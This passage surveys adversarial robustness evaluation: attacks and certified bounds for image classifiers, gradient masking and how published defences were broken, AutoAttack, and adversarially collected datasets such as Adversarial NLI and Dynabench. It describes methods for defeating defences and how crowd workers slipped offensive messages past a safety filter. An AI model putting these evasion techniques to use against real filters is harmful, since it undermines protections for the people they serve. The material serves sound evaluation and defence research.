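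To see whether a better search could lower accuracy much further, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The final losses for each picture clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that methods relying only on gradients would not find much worse changes than PGD does. They acknowledged that a rare and far more damaging change could still exist, since no number of restarts can rule one out.

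### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Because a search can miss harmful changes, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and only a mathematical proof can supply a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap on the right the model's *obscurity* to the attack. They contrast it with the sampling error in ordinary accuracy, which is as likely to make the figure slightly too high as slightly too low, and which shrinks with more test pictures. Measured accuracy under attack is biased upward when the search misses harmful changes, and adding test pictures doesn't correct this.

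Certified methods can prove that no harmful change exists within the limit. Exact methods determine whether one exists, but as of 2019 none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal units. Conservative methods either prove that none exists or give no answer, so they can fail to certify a robust model.

*Randomised smoothing*, a method from Cohen and colleagues, provides a guarantee without analysing the network. It adds random noise to a picture many times, has an ordinary classifier label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If an adversary changes the picture slightly, the distribution of noisy copies also changes only slightly, so a label with a large majority remains the most common. The guarantee covers this whole procedure, not the classifier alone.

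Suppose the noise on each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the most common label has a share of at least p, where p is more than half. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change with an ℓ₂ size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies come out as "cat", R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. If 99% do, R rises to 1.16.

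The proof uses the classifier that loses the most "cat" votes when the picture shifts, among all those that label at least 90% of these noisy copies "cat". This classifier is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the shift. After a shift of size d, it still labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the copies "cat", where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That share is 61% for a shift of 0.5 and falls to half at R, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. For a linear classifier, the certificate is exact. The photograph in the earlier example lies 0.79 from the boundary in ℓ₂ distance, and smoothing would certify up to that distance if the vote shares were known perfectly.

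In practice a computer has to estimate the vote shares by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each picture to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to put a lower limit on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. They certified a sample of 500 pictures from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and each picture took 110 seconds.

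| ℓ₂ radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%, so these results were substantial, but the budgets are small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ₂ size of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table. If an adversary may change every value, a radius of 3.0 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to about 2/255 each. A certified figure and an attack figure therefore give lower and upper bounds on worst-case accuracy only if both describe the same model, distance and budget.

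A certificate, like a robust accuracy figure, covers only the pictures that were checked. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best uncertified defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than anything that could be proved. Those estimates all came from attacks, so they could be too high if the attacks missed a small change that would have fooled the model.

### When the gradient is hidden

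A search that follows gradients fails to find harmful changes if the gradient is zero, random or missing, even though those changes may all still exist. Researchers call this *gradient masking*, and developers often cause it unintentionally.

Overconfidence alone can make a gradient-based attack fail. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 9, 7 and 4, which the usual formula turns into a probability of about 88% for the first class. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking, so the classifier's decisions stay the same. But the first probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient of the usual loss, *cross-entropy*, becomes zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. The model's gradient was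 zero for almost every pixel value, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing its scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Uesato and colleagues re-examined several published defences that they suspected were hiding harmful changes instead of removing them. They reproduced each defence's reported performance, then designed an attack specifically for that defence.

| Defence | Pictures and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
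|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which adjusts each picture to look more like the training data | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | About 10% |
| JPEG compression before classification | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | About 1% |
| A network that cleans pictures before classification | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Training on PGD's altered pictures | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | No improvement on PGD |

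The cleaning network had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers didn't know which defence they faced. Its developers had also run what they called a white-box test, but they made the altered pictures for the undefended classifier and then passed them through the cleaner. Uesato and colleagues defeated the defence by running ordinary PGD on the cleaner and classifier together, as one network.

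JPEG compression has no usable gradient, and PixelDefend's long chain of adjustments makes the gradient vanish. To attack these defenses, Uesato and colleagues estimated the gradient from the model's scores. Their program nudges all pixels at once in random directions, compares the scores for opposite nudges, and averages the results over many tries. To attack random resizing, they searched for changes that fooled the model on average over the random choices.

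They also tested a detector that flagged pictures to which a model of ordinary images assigned a low probability. It caught 99.7% of altered pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. The search for altered pictures had aimed only to cause wrong answers, so they changed it to find pictures that caused wrong answers and were also probable under the model. The detector caught none of these new pictures at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

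The network trained on PGD's output held up against the gradient-free search, which left it with 51% accuracy, higher than PGD did. The search succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of pictures. This supports Mądry and colleagues' conjecture for that kind of network, though Uesato and colleagues call the evidence far from conclusive.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reached similar conclusions in the same months of 2018. According to Uesato and colleagues, the three showed that many defences contained parts that only masked gradients. They studied defences from one of that year's main conferences and, Carlini and colleagues report, spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

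### Checking that the search was strong

Some results are impossible if an attack is working properly. Carlini and colleagues recommend looking for these:

- **A many-step attack does worse than a one-step attack.** The longer search has probably gone wrong, for example because its steps are too large.
- **A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.** Every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one.
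- **Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget.** The adversary could simply replace the picture with one from another class.
- **A search without gradients succeeds where a gradient search fails.** This should be rare on any individual picture, and it is strong evidence of gradient masking.
- **Pictures made to fool a similar model work better than pictures made for the model itself.** This is an example of what Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion".

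If doubling the number of steps makes the attack more successful, the search hadn't finished, but if it changes nothing, the search may have finished or may be stuck. Croce and Hein found that the loss in PGD typically stops rising after a few steps, and that very small step sizes avoid this without giving better results. Running 1,000 steps is therefore poor evidence that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box searches at 8/255 generally finish within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite one case that needed a million.

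Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could probably pass every check on their list, and they ask developers to try to break their own defences with attacks designed for them. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, before running an attack, whether it would find harmful changes if they existed.

### Standard attacks and leaderboards

Tailored attacks take skill, and developers have little incentive to break their own work. Croce and Hein noticed that even papers that tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' advice sometimes produced poor evaluations. So they built AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings for the user to adjust. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

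Two of the attacks are improved versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps twice the size of the budget. At set checkpoints they halve the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then restart from the best point so far. One of them uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that rescaling can't hide, the *difference of logits ratio*:

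$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 9, 7 and 4, with the first class correct, the result is −(9 − 7)/(9 − 4), or −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the result, which is positive only when the model's answer is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn. Its remaining attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per picture.

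The choice of loss seems to matter more than the choice of step size. On 43 defended models, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with a loss based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Automatic step sizes lowered these averages only to 54.00% and 49.46%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. Using the same attacks on every model makes the results comparable, but a new defence can defeat all four attacks in a way nobody foresaw, so AutoAttack doesn't replace an attack designed for that defence.

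RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the leaderboard as covering more than 120 defended models. For each model, RobustBench lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack. Where the two differ, someone has found a stronger attack than AutoAttack on that model, and the lower figure should be used.

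Even a standard attack can vary in strength between implementations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) used AttackBench to compare 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack was allowed the same number of queries to the model. For each network, AttackBench recorded the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each perturbation budget, then scored each attack by how closely it matched those lowest accuracies across all budgets. On CIFAR-10, the automatic-step version of PGD used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Two teams could therefore test the same model with the same named attack and publish very different robust accuracies.

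AttackBench scores each attack relative to the best attack in the comparison. A perfect score means that no other attack in the comparison did better, so the model's true worst-case accuracy may still be lower than the accuracy measured under that attack.

### Reporting the result

A robust accuracy figure should be reported with its distance measure, its budget and the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. A curve of accuracy against budget is better than a single figure, partly because it makes several of the impossible results easy to spot. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the attack's settings, the code and the trained model, so that others can try to lower the figure. Given AttackBench's results, the name and version of the software library should be reported too.

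A tester who runs several attacks should combine the results picture by picture. Suppose one attack breaks pictures 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks pictures 21 to 60. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, but an adversary can choose whichever attack works on each picture, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. Readers couldn't work this out from a table that listed only the two separate results.

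A new defence should be compared with the latest figures for older defences. If a paper claimed 99% accuracy and later work reduced that to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

### Small changes to text

A small change is hard to define for text, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning, as when "highly original" becomes "hardly original". Programs that attack text classifiers usually limit the number of words they replace and use automatic scores to check that the meaning stays similar. Human readers need to judge whether the altered text keeps its meaning, but in past studies researchers rarely asked enough people.

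Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, reviewed the human checks in earlier papers on text attacks and found that some papers had none. Of the papers with a known number of participants, all but one had 20 or fewer. The exception had 297, but they judged the naturalness of individual words instead of whole sentences. Morris and colleagues independently checked two attacks in 2020, with ten participants.

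Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 texts. They ran nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers that label film and service reviews as positive or negative, and selected altered reviews that had fooled the classifier. Each participant first saw five altered reviews mixed with five originals, with no review appearing in both versions. They labelled each one as positive or negative, rated its clarity and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. In later parts, they tried to pick out the replaced words and compared altered reviews with their originals.

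| Measure | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants gave the correct label | 88.78% | 71.86% |
| Participants suspected a computer had altered the text | 21.43% | 60.33% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

For the attack that best preserved the label, participants gave the expected answer 87.5% of the time, about as often as for the originals. For the two attacks that preserved it worst, they did so 55.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These two were also among the attacks that aroused the least suspicion. They often seem to have produced natural sentences by changing the meaning.

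Replacing more words made a text seem more suspicious and less clear, but had no detectable effect on whether people labeled it correctly. With images, a tighter perturbation budget makes it safer to assume that the correct label hasn't changed. On this evidence, when the budget is a limit on replaced words, tightening it makes the text look more natural but doesn't make that assumption any safer. Automatic checks were also a poor substitute for readers. A grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while participants reported errors in 38.9%.

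These results suggest that attacks on text can make a classifier look less robust than it is. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack appears to flip 50 of them, leaving 40% accuracy under attack. In the survey, people mislabelled altered texts about 17 percentage points more often than originals. If the same holds here, eight or nine of the 50 "errors" may be reasonable labels for reviews whose meaning has changed, and robust accuracy could be about 48%. It could also be lower than that, because other edits that preserve the meaning might fool the classifier on those reviews. Accuracy under attack is therefore a reliable upper bound on robust accuracy for text only if people have relabelled the altered texts and the tester has discarded those whose meaning changed.

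Whether a text also needs to look natural depends on the purpose of the test. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that spam and fake news have to convince human readers, so an attack that produces garbled sentences is a weak threat. A tester who only wants to measure a classifier's stability can accept clumsy sentences as long as their labels are right. The survey covered English reviews of up to 50 words, sampled evenly across different amounts of alteration, up to 40% of the words. An attack that usually replaces only a word or two would probably arouse less suspicion than the survey's averages suggest.

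## Building a test set from a model's failures

Programs that attack text classifiers often change a sentence's meaning by accident, so people have to check whether the original label still holds. Dataset builders can avoid this problem by giving up small edits. They can have people write new examples that a target model gets wrong (adversarial data collection), or use models to discard the easy examples from an existing pool (adversarial filtering). *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts et al., 2020) distinguishes the two by whether writers get feedback from the model. A writer who sees the model's answers can look for weaknesses and adapt, whereas a filter usually runs after the writing is finished.

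### Adversarial NLI: three rounds, with a stronger target each time

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected examples for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether, given the passage, the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Models already scored above 90% on SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, but they could get many of the answers right by using shortcuts. A model given only SNLI's statements got 71.8% right, compared with about 33% for guessing.

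Each round of collection went as follows:

1. A crowd worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk receives a passage and a label, such as "definitely incorrect", and writes a statement to fit the label.
2. The target model labels the statement at once, and the worker sees the probability it assigns to each label.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why it might have failed.
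4. Two other workers label the example. If both agree with the writer, it counts as verified. If they split, a third worker decides. If the verifiers agree with each other on a different label, they overrule the writer, and the example can be used only for training. If nobody agrees, the builders discard it.
5. The builders train a new model on the enlarged data and start the next round against it.

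Workers earned a bonus for each verified error, and the pay rose as the rounds became harder.

In one example from round 2, the passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The writer had to write a statement that was definitely incorrect, and wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The model labelled this definitely correct. One verifier agreed with the writer, another chose "neither", and a third sided with the writer.

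The target in round 1 was BERT-Large, a language model that Nie and colleagues had trained on SNLI and a similar dataset. For rounds 2 and 3 they used RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same family, and also trained it on the data from earlier rounds.

| Round | Target | Training / development / test examples | Model disagreed with the writer | Verified model errors | Average tries per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
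| 1 | BERT-Large | 16,946 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 45,460 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several retrained RoBERTa models | 100,459 / 1,200 / 1,200 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 |

The gap between the two percentages reflects the apparent model errors that the verifiers didn't confirm. These made up about 38% of apparent errors in round 1 and about half in rounds 2 and 3. A builder who skipped verification would have added thousands of disputed labels to the dataset and counted them as model failures.

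Writers also took longer to find each verified error, averaging 199 seconds in round 1 and 355 in round 2. On Wikipedia passages, the verified error rate fell to 6.92% in round 3. Round 3 looks slightly easier for the writers than round 2 overall, but it added passages from news, fiction, transcripts and instructions.

The development sets (for tuning models) and the test sets contain only verified errors. The training sets also include statements that the target labelled correctly, which make up most of the data. Nie and colleagues' totals imply roughly 16,000 verified errors among about 169,000 examples. The development and test sets contain 6,400 of those errors, so only about 6% of the training examples can be verified errors.

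A model can also learn the habits of particular writers, so Nie and colleagues used some writers' examples only in the test sets. A RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds scored 49.7% on those examples and 53.7% on the test sets as a whole, though Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible.

An expert who reviewed 500 development examples from each round flagged 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable. Some labels also go out of date. One statement gives the horror film *Toolbox Murders* two ages, 41 and 15. Two verifiers accepted it because the 1978 original and the 2004 remake share a title. The statement was true in 2019 but is false in 2026, so a model that correctly rejects it in 2026 is marked wrong.

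### AdversarialQA: one procedure, three targets

Bartolo and colleagues ran the same procedure against three models to see how the choice of target changes the questions people write. They built a dataset from each model, each with 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions. The three datasets together are called AdversarialQA.

The writer reads a Wikipedia passage, asks a question about it and highlights the answer in the text. The target model also picks out a stretch of text, and a program compares the two answers by the words they share:

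$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the writer's answer} + \text{words in the model's answer}}$$

If the score is above 40%, the model wins and the writer must try again. For example, if the writer highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", the score is 80% and the model wins. The rule avoids penalising a model for a harmless extra word, but it can still count a usable answer as a failure. For instance, if the writer highlights "1998" and the model answers "New York City in early 1998", the score is about 29% and the writer wins.

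| Target | F₁ on ordinary questions | Writers' success rate | Questions that passed the human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, an older kind of network | 77.5% | 59.4% | 87.95% |
| BERT-Large | 90.3% | 47.1% | 85.41% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 93.6% | 44.0% | 82.63% |

For the human check, three other people tried to answer each development and test question. Bartolo and colleagues kept a question if at least one of them gave an answer that matched the writer's. This is less strict than the agreement Nie and colleagues required. Passing the check shows that a person can find the intended answer, but not that most people would choose it.

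They also reviewed a sample of each worker's output by hand. The sample grew slowly with the amount of work, so they checked 11 tasks for a worker who had completed 100 and 16 for one who had completed 1,000. They discarded everything written by any worker whose success rate in this review fell below 80%. The project cost about $27,000, or roughly 75 cents a question.

Writers had to paraphrase more when the target model was stronger, because a model could often find the answer by matching words. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, the ordinary dataset used to train the targets, compared with 2.2 for questions written against BiDAF and 2.0 for those written against RoBERTa. Questions written against the stronger model were also harder for people. A randomly chosen validator gave exactly the writer's answer to 62.6% of the BiDAF test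 questions and 58.7% of the RoBERTa ones.

### A matching set written without a target

Neither project had a control group of the same workers writing freely. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) did collect a comparison set for *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, in which they built a filter for offensive messages. They defined a message as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Crowd workers wrote messages that they considered offensive but the filter marked as safe. After every 1,000 such messages, the researchers retrained the filter and started again, for three rounds. For the comparison set, they collected 3,000 offensive messages under nearly identical instructions, but with no filter to beat.

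A blind comparison of 100 messages from each collection (round 1 only, for the adversarial one) shows what having a target changed.

| Share of messages with | No target | Written to beat the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| A need for world knowledge | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

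The target is the most likely cause of these differences because the instructions were otherwise the same. A builder who collects only adversarial examples can't tell whether an unusual feature comes from the target, the instructions or the workers.

Three rounds of repairs made the filter better at judging isolated messages, and workers found it harder to beat each time. They could score up to five points per session, with two tries for each point, and the average fell from 4.56 in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. This gave workers new ways past the filter, and the average rose to 2.89 against the version that had done best in the earlier rounds. One worker answered someone who said they loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count", which is harmless on its own.

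The workers tried only to write offensive messages that the filter would mark as safe, never innocent messages that it would mark as offensive. The safe messages in the test set came from ordinary small talk, and there were nine for every offensive one. The dataset therefore tests whether a filter misses disguised insults, but it reveals little about whether the filter would block someone who quotes an insult to complain about it.

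### Filtering with weak classifiers

AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering) removes examples from an existing dataset without involving writers. *WinoGrande* (2019), by Sakaguchi and colleagues, introduced it as a lighter version of an earlier method that retrained a model at every step, which took a great deal of computation with models like BERT. AFLite instead runs a large language model over the data once and trains many small classifiers on its output.

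Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, give the procedure in full:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, then set that part aside. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Split these examples at random. Train a weak classifier, usually a linear one, on one part and have it predict the labels of the other part. Repeat this *m* times with new splits.
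3. Give each example a *predictability score*, which is the share of its predictions that were correct. Only predictions by classifiers that didn't train on the example count.
4. Remove the *k* examples with the highest scores, but never one whose score is below a threshold τ.
5. Return to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than *k* examples reach the threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

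*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of how models reason about the order of events, uses 20 classifiers and removes examples that score above 0.8. If an example is held out in 16 of the 20 splits and the classifiers label it correctly 14 times, its score is 0.875 and it is removed. If they label it correctly 12 times, its score is 0.75 and it stays.

The procedure approximates a problem that is too large to solve exactly. For a set of examples S, let T be a randomly chosen part of fixed size, and define

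$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\text{accuracy on } T \text{ of a weak classifier trained on the rest of } S\right]$$

A builder wants the subset of at least a given size with the lowest R, but there are far too many subsets to try them all. Le Bras and colleagues show that R is the average of the examples' predictability scores, so removing the highest-scoring examples lowers it fastest. If five examples score 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.70, and removing the top two lowers it to 0.53. The scores can change once the classifiers are retrained on the smaller set, so AFLite removes examples in small batches and recomputes the scores each time.

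To check that AFLite removes shortcuts, Le Bras and colleagues built a dataset that contained some. They arranged points of two classes in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed their class. A linear classifier could then solve the task. After AFLite filtered the data, far fewer of the points with extra features remained and the linear classifier failed again, but a classifier that could draw curved boundaries still succeeded.

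On SNLI, AFLite cut about 550,000 examples to 182,000, and model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. Le Bras and colleagues report that human performance stayed high. It is harder to know what the filter removed here than in the experiment with circles, because nobody planted the shortcuts in SNLI. A weak classifier may label an example correctly because the writer left an accidental clue or because the example is easy. In either case the example gets a high score, and AFLite removes it.

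The language model in step 1 also affects the result, because it produces the numbers that AFLite's weak classifiers use to filter examples. Le Bras and colleagues used RoBERTa for SNLI, so the filter removed examples that were easy to classify from RoBERTa's numbers. A builder who starts with a different model will probably keep a somewhat different set.

Builders can also filter an evaluation set using classifiers that never trained on it. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) adapts AFLite by training the weak classifiers on the training data and using them to score the evaluation examples as well.

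### Filtering machine-written answers and unaltered photographs

A builder can make a multiple-choice question harder by replacing its wrong answers. In *SWAG* (2018), by Zellers and colleagues, models choose the most plausible continuation of a described situation. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each question, and a filter reduced them to nine that were hard to tell from the real one. Crowd workers then saw five of the nine and helped select the final wrong answers, because an ending that fools a program may also be reasonable.

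BERT soon solved SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers et al., 2019) traced this to the small language model that wrote the endings, whose style differed from human writing in ways that the original filter missed and BERT detected. When the researchers filtered the same kind of endings again with BERT-Large, its accuracy levelled off at about 75%, because even the best of the machine's endings were recognisable. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%.

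A filter can only select from the examples in its pool, so if every wrong ending has the same giveaway, choosing the best nine of 1,023 doesn't remove it. Human writers who see the target model's answers can change their approach when one fails, but they cost more and produce fewer examples.

ImageNet-A, a 2019 dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, consists of ordinary photographs that an image classifier gets wrong. Nobody alters the pictures, so these "adversarial examples" have no perturbation budget, and a model's score on them is not its robust accuracy. Le Bras and colleagues also ran AFLite on the photographs in ImageNet. It kept more varied pictures, such as a butterfly's cocoon and birds in unusual poses, and removed many that looked alike.

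### Choices the builder has to make

With a single target model, some of the failures are accidents of one training run. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each of their three targets on the same data, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting values and the order of the examples. The original models had answered none of their own test questions exactly right, but the retrained copies answered 11.6% (BiDAF), 18.9% (BERT) and 16.1% (RoBERTa) of the same questions exactly right. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several targets so that the questions depend less on any one of them.

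Builders who use several target models can require each attempt to fool one chosen at random or all of them. Nie and colleagues picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt. From round 2 onwards, Dinan and colleagues required a message to get past both the original filter and the latest one, but in single-message rounds the original filter rarely (less than 1% of the time) caught a message that the latest one missed. A second target is more useful if it has different weaknesses. For this reason, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) paired two different architectures in a fourth round of Adversarial NLI, reported in *Dynabench*, a paper about a platform for collecting such data.

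A frozen target makes comparisons simple because every writer faces the same model. This suited Bartolo and colleagues, who wanted to compare three targets. But writers can keep exploiting the same weakness if the target is never updated. In Dinan and colleagues' third round, about 83% of the messages got past the original filter, but only about 19% got past the latest one. If the original filter had been the only target, most of the messages would have counted as successes even though the latest filter already caught them.

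Updating the target pushes writers towards new weaknesses, but it makes rounds harder to compare. In Adversarial NLI, reasoning about numbers was common in round 1 and much rarer in round 3. The target had improved, but the passages had also changed. The earlier passages came only from Wikipedia, whose articles usually give dates in their first lines, so they lent themselves to questions about numbers. A builder who wants to measure the effect of a new target should keep the source material the same.

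Crowd workers are relatively cheap and plentiful. Paying for stricter credentials doesn't necessarily help. When Bartolo and colleagues tried Mechanical Turk's "Master" workers, they saw no substantial difference in quality, but output fell by nearly 90%. Experts are a better choice when the right answer takes specialist judgement or when ordinary writers rarely fool the model. For a hate-speech dataset on Dynabench, the builders hired and trained analysts because the subject was so difficult.

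Experts are few, and a model may learn their habits. The hate-speech analysts dealt with this problem partly by making pairs. For about half of the entries in the last three rounds, they changed the text as little as possible to flip its correct label. A model can't tell the two versions apart by the writer's style, because the same person wrote both.

A test set that contains only a model's failures is short and difficult, and each item exposes a known error. But the target model scores zero, or close to it, because the items were selected for its errors. To learn how easily people can fool the model, a builder has to count every attempt. The RoBERTa models in round 2 of Adversarial NLI scored only about 19% on that round's test set, yet fewer than one in twelve of the statements that determined writers produced led to a verified error. Nie and colleagues point out that comparing this error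 rate between models requires equally good writers and equally difficult passages.

Published error rates also need checking before they are compared. Kiela and colleagues report a rate of 33.24% for 170,294 natural language inference examples, defined as verified errors divided by all examples. Nearly all of these examples appear to come from the first three rounds of Adversarial NLI, for which Nie and colleagues report an overall rate of 9.52%. Even if the model got every remaining example wrong, the combined rate would be only about 10%. The two groups must have counted differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that models got worse.

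### Dynabench and continuous updating

Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench to turn these separate projects into a lasting system. Models were outperforming people on new benchmarks within a few years, and sometimes within one, but still failed on simple examples outside those benchmarks. The team proposed collecting data in rounds indefinitely. Whenever a better model appeared, it would become the next target, and the examples it got wrong would form the next test set.

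Dynabench ran in a web browser. A visitor wrote an example, immediately saw the model's probabilities, and could inspect which words had influenced its answer. Other people then checked the result. The platform opened with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech. The sentiment project also compared ways of prompting writers, and those who edited a real review produced more varied language than those who started from scratch.

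Kiela and colleagues discuss several objections to the plan:

- **Writers may chase one weakness at a time.** A new model could fix the latest problem and bring back an old one. They recommend testing on every earlier round as well as the newest, just as software engineers keep their old tests.
- **The examples may be unnatural.** People trying to fool a machine don't write like people trying to communicate. Kiela and colleagues would combine adversarial examples with ordinary ones, so that an evaluation covers both the average case and the worst case.
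- **Scores from different years won't be comparable.** They reply that translation researchers already accept this, since their annual competitions use new test data each time.
- **Nobody can include future models as targets.** They accept this criticism. Using several good models may approximate later ones, but they offer no guarantee.
- **It costs more.** An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI. The cost would rise as models improved, because more attempts would fail. The extra money would be well spent only if the datasets stayed useful for longer.

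The platform worked best for tasks with a clear right answer. With free-form text, a program can't easily decide whether the writer has fooled the model, so the writer can't get a reliable verdict immediately. Kiela and colleagues suggested asking the writer to judge or turning the task into multiple choice, and left the rest to later research. This limitation matters more now that so many evaluations are of chat models.

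They also wanted anyone to be able to run a task on the platform. The following year, *Dynatask* (2022) provided a shared software library for creating Dynabench tasks. However, continuous updating has not replaced the fixed test set, and recent benchmarks are often built adversarially but not continuously updated.

### Recent benchmarks and ABench

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) used leading models to screen expert-written questions and kept ones the models failed. Other researchers call a benchmark adversarial because of how its questions were designed, whether or not any model failed them. Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026) do this in *ABench*.

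ABench tests whether chat models hold to a set of values drawn from official Chinese frameworks and sociological literature. Ten graduate students in political theory wrote its 2,895 questions and a reference answer for each. Each question gives the model a role, such as a doctor or diplomat, and makes a request that contains a hidden trap. A language model then rated each question from 1 to 3 for its relevance to the value it tests and the cleverness of its trap. Three other graduate students reviewed the results, focusing on questions with low ratings, and sent faulty ones back for revision.

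A model takes part in this process as a reviewer. Yang and colleagues describe no target for the writers to beat and no step that removes questions because models answered them well. The process therefore doesn't make any model start at zero, and a high score is possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 86.26 out of 100 and was the only one of the 16 models tested to average above 60. GPT-5.1 averaged 41.72 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 31.92.

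The scores depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. In one question, an ageing football captain wants an open letter that forces the coach to keep him in the team despite his declining performance. Three models earned full marks by following the requested format but removing the letter's hostile logic. Most of the others wrote what the user wanted and scored zero. Another builder might have accepted those letters, since helping someone make a selfish argument isn't obviously an error. Verifiers can usually settle whether a passage supports a statement, but here they must share the benchmark's values to agree on the answer. Yang and colleagues say that the scores measure alignment with a particular regional framework, not with universal ethics.

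The scoring also relies on one model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, which wrote the criteria for every question, subject to human spot checks, and graded the answers. It was one of the models tested, and came fourth. To check its grading, Yang and colleagues had two other models grade the answers that six of the tested models gave to 435 of the questions, and the ranking of the six stayed the same. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which model grades, but it can't show whether different criteria would have changed the ranking.

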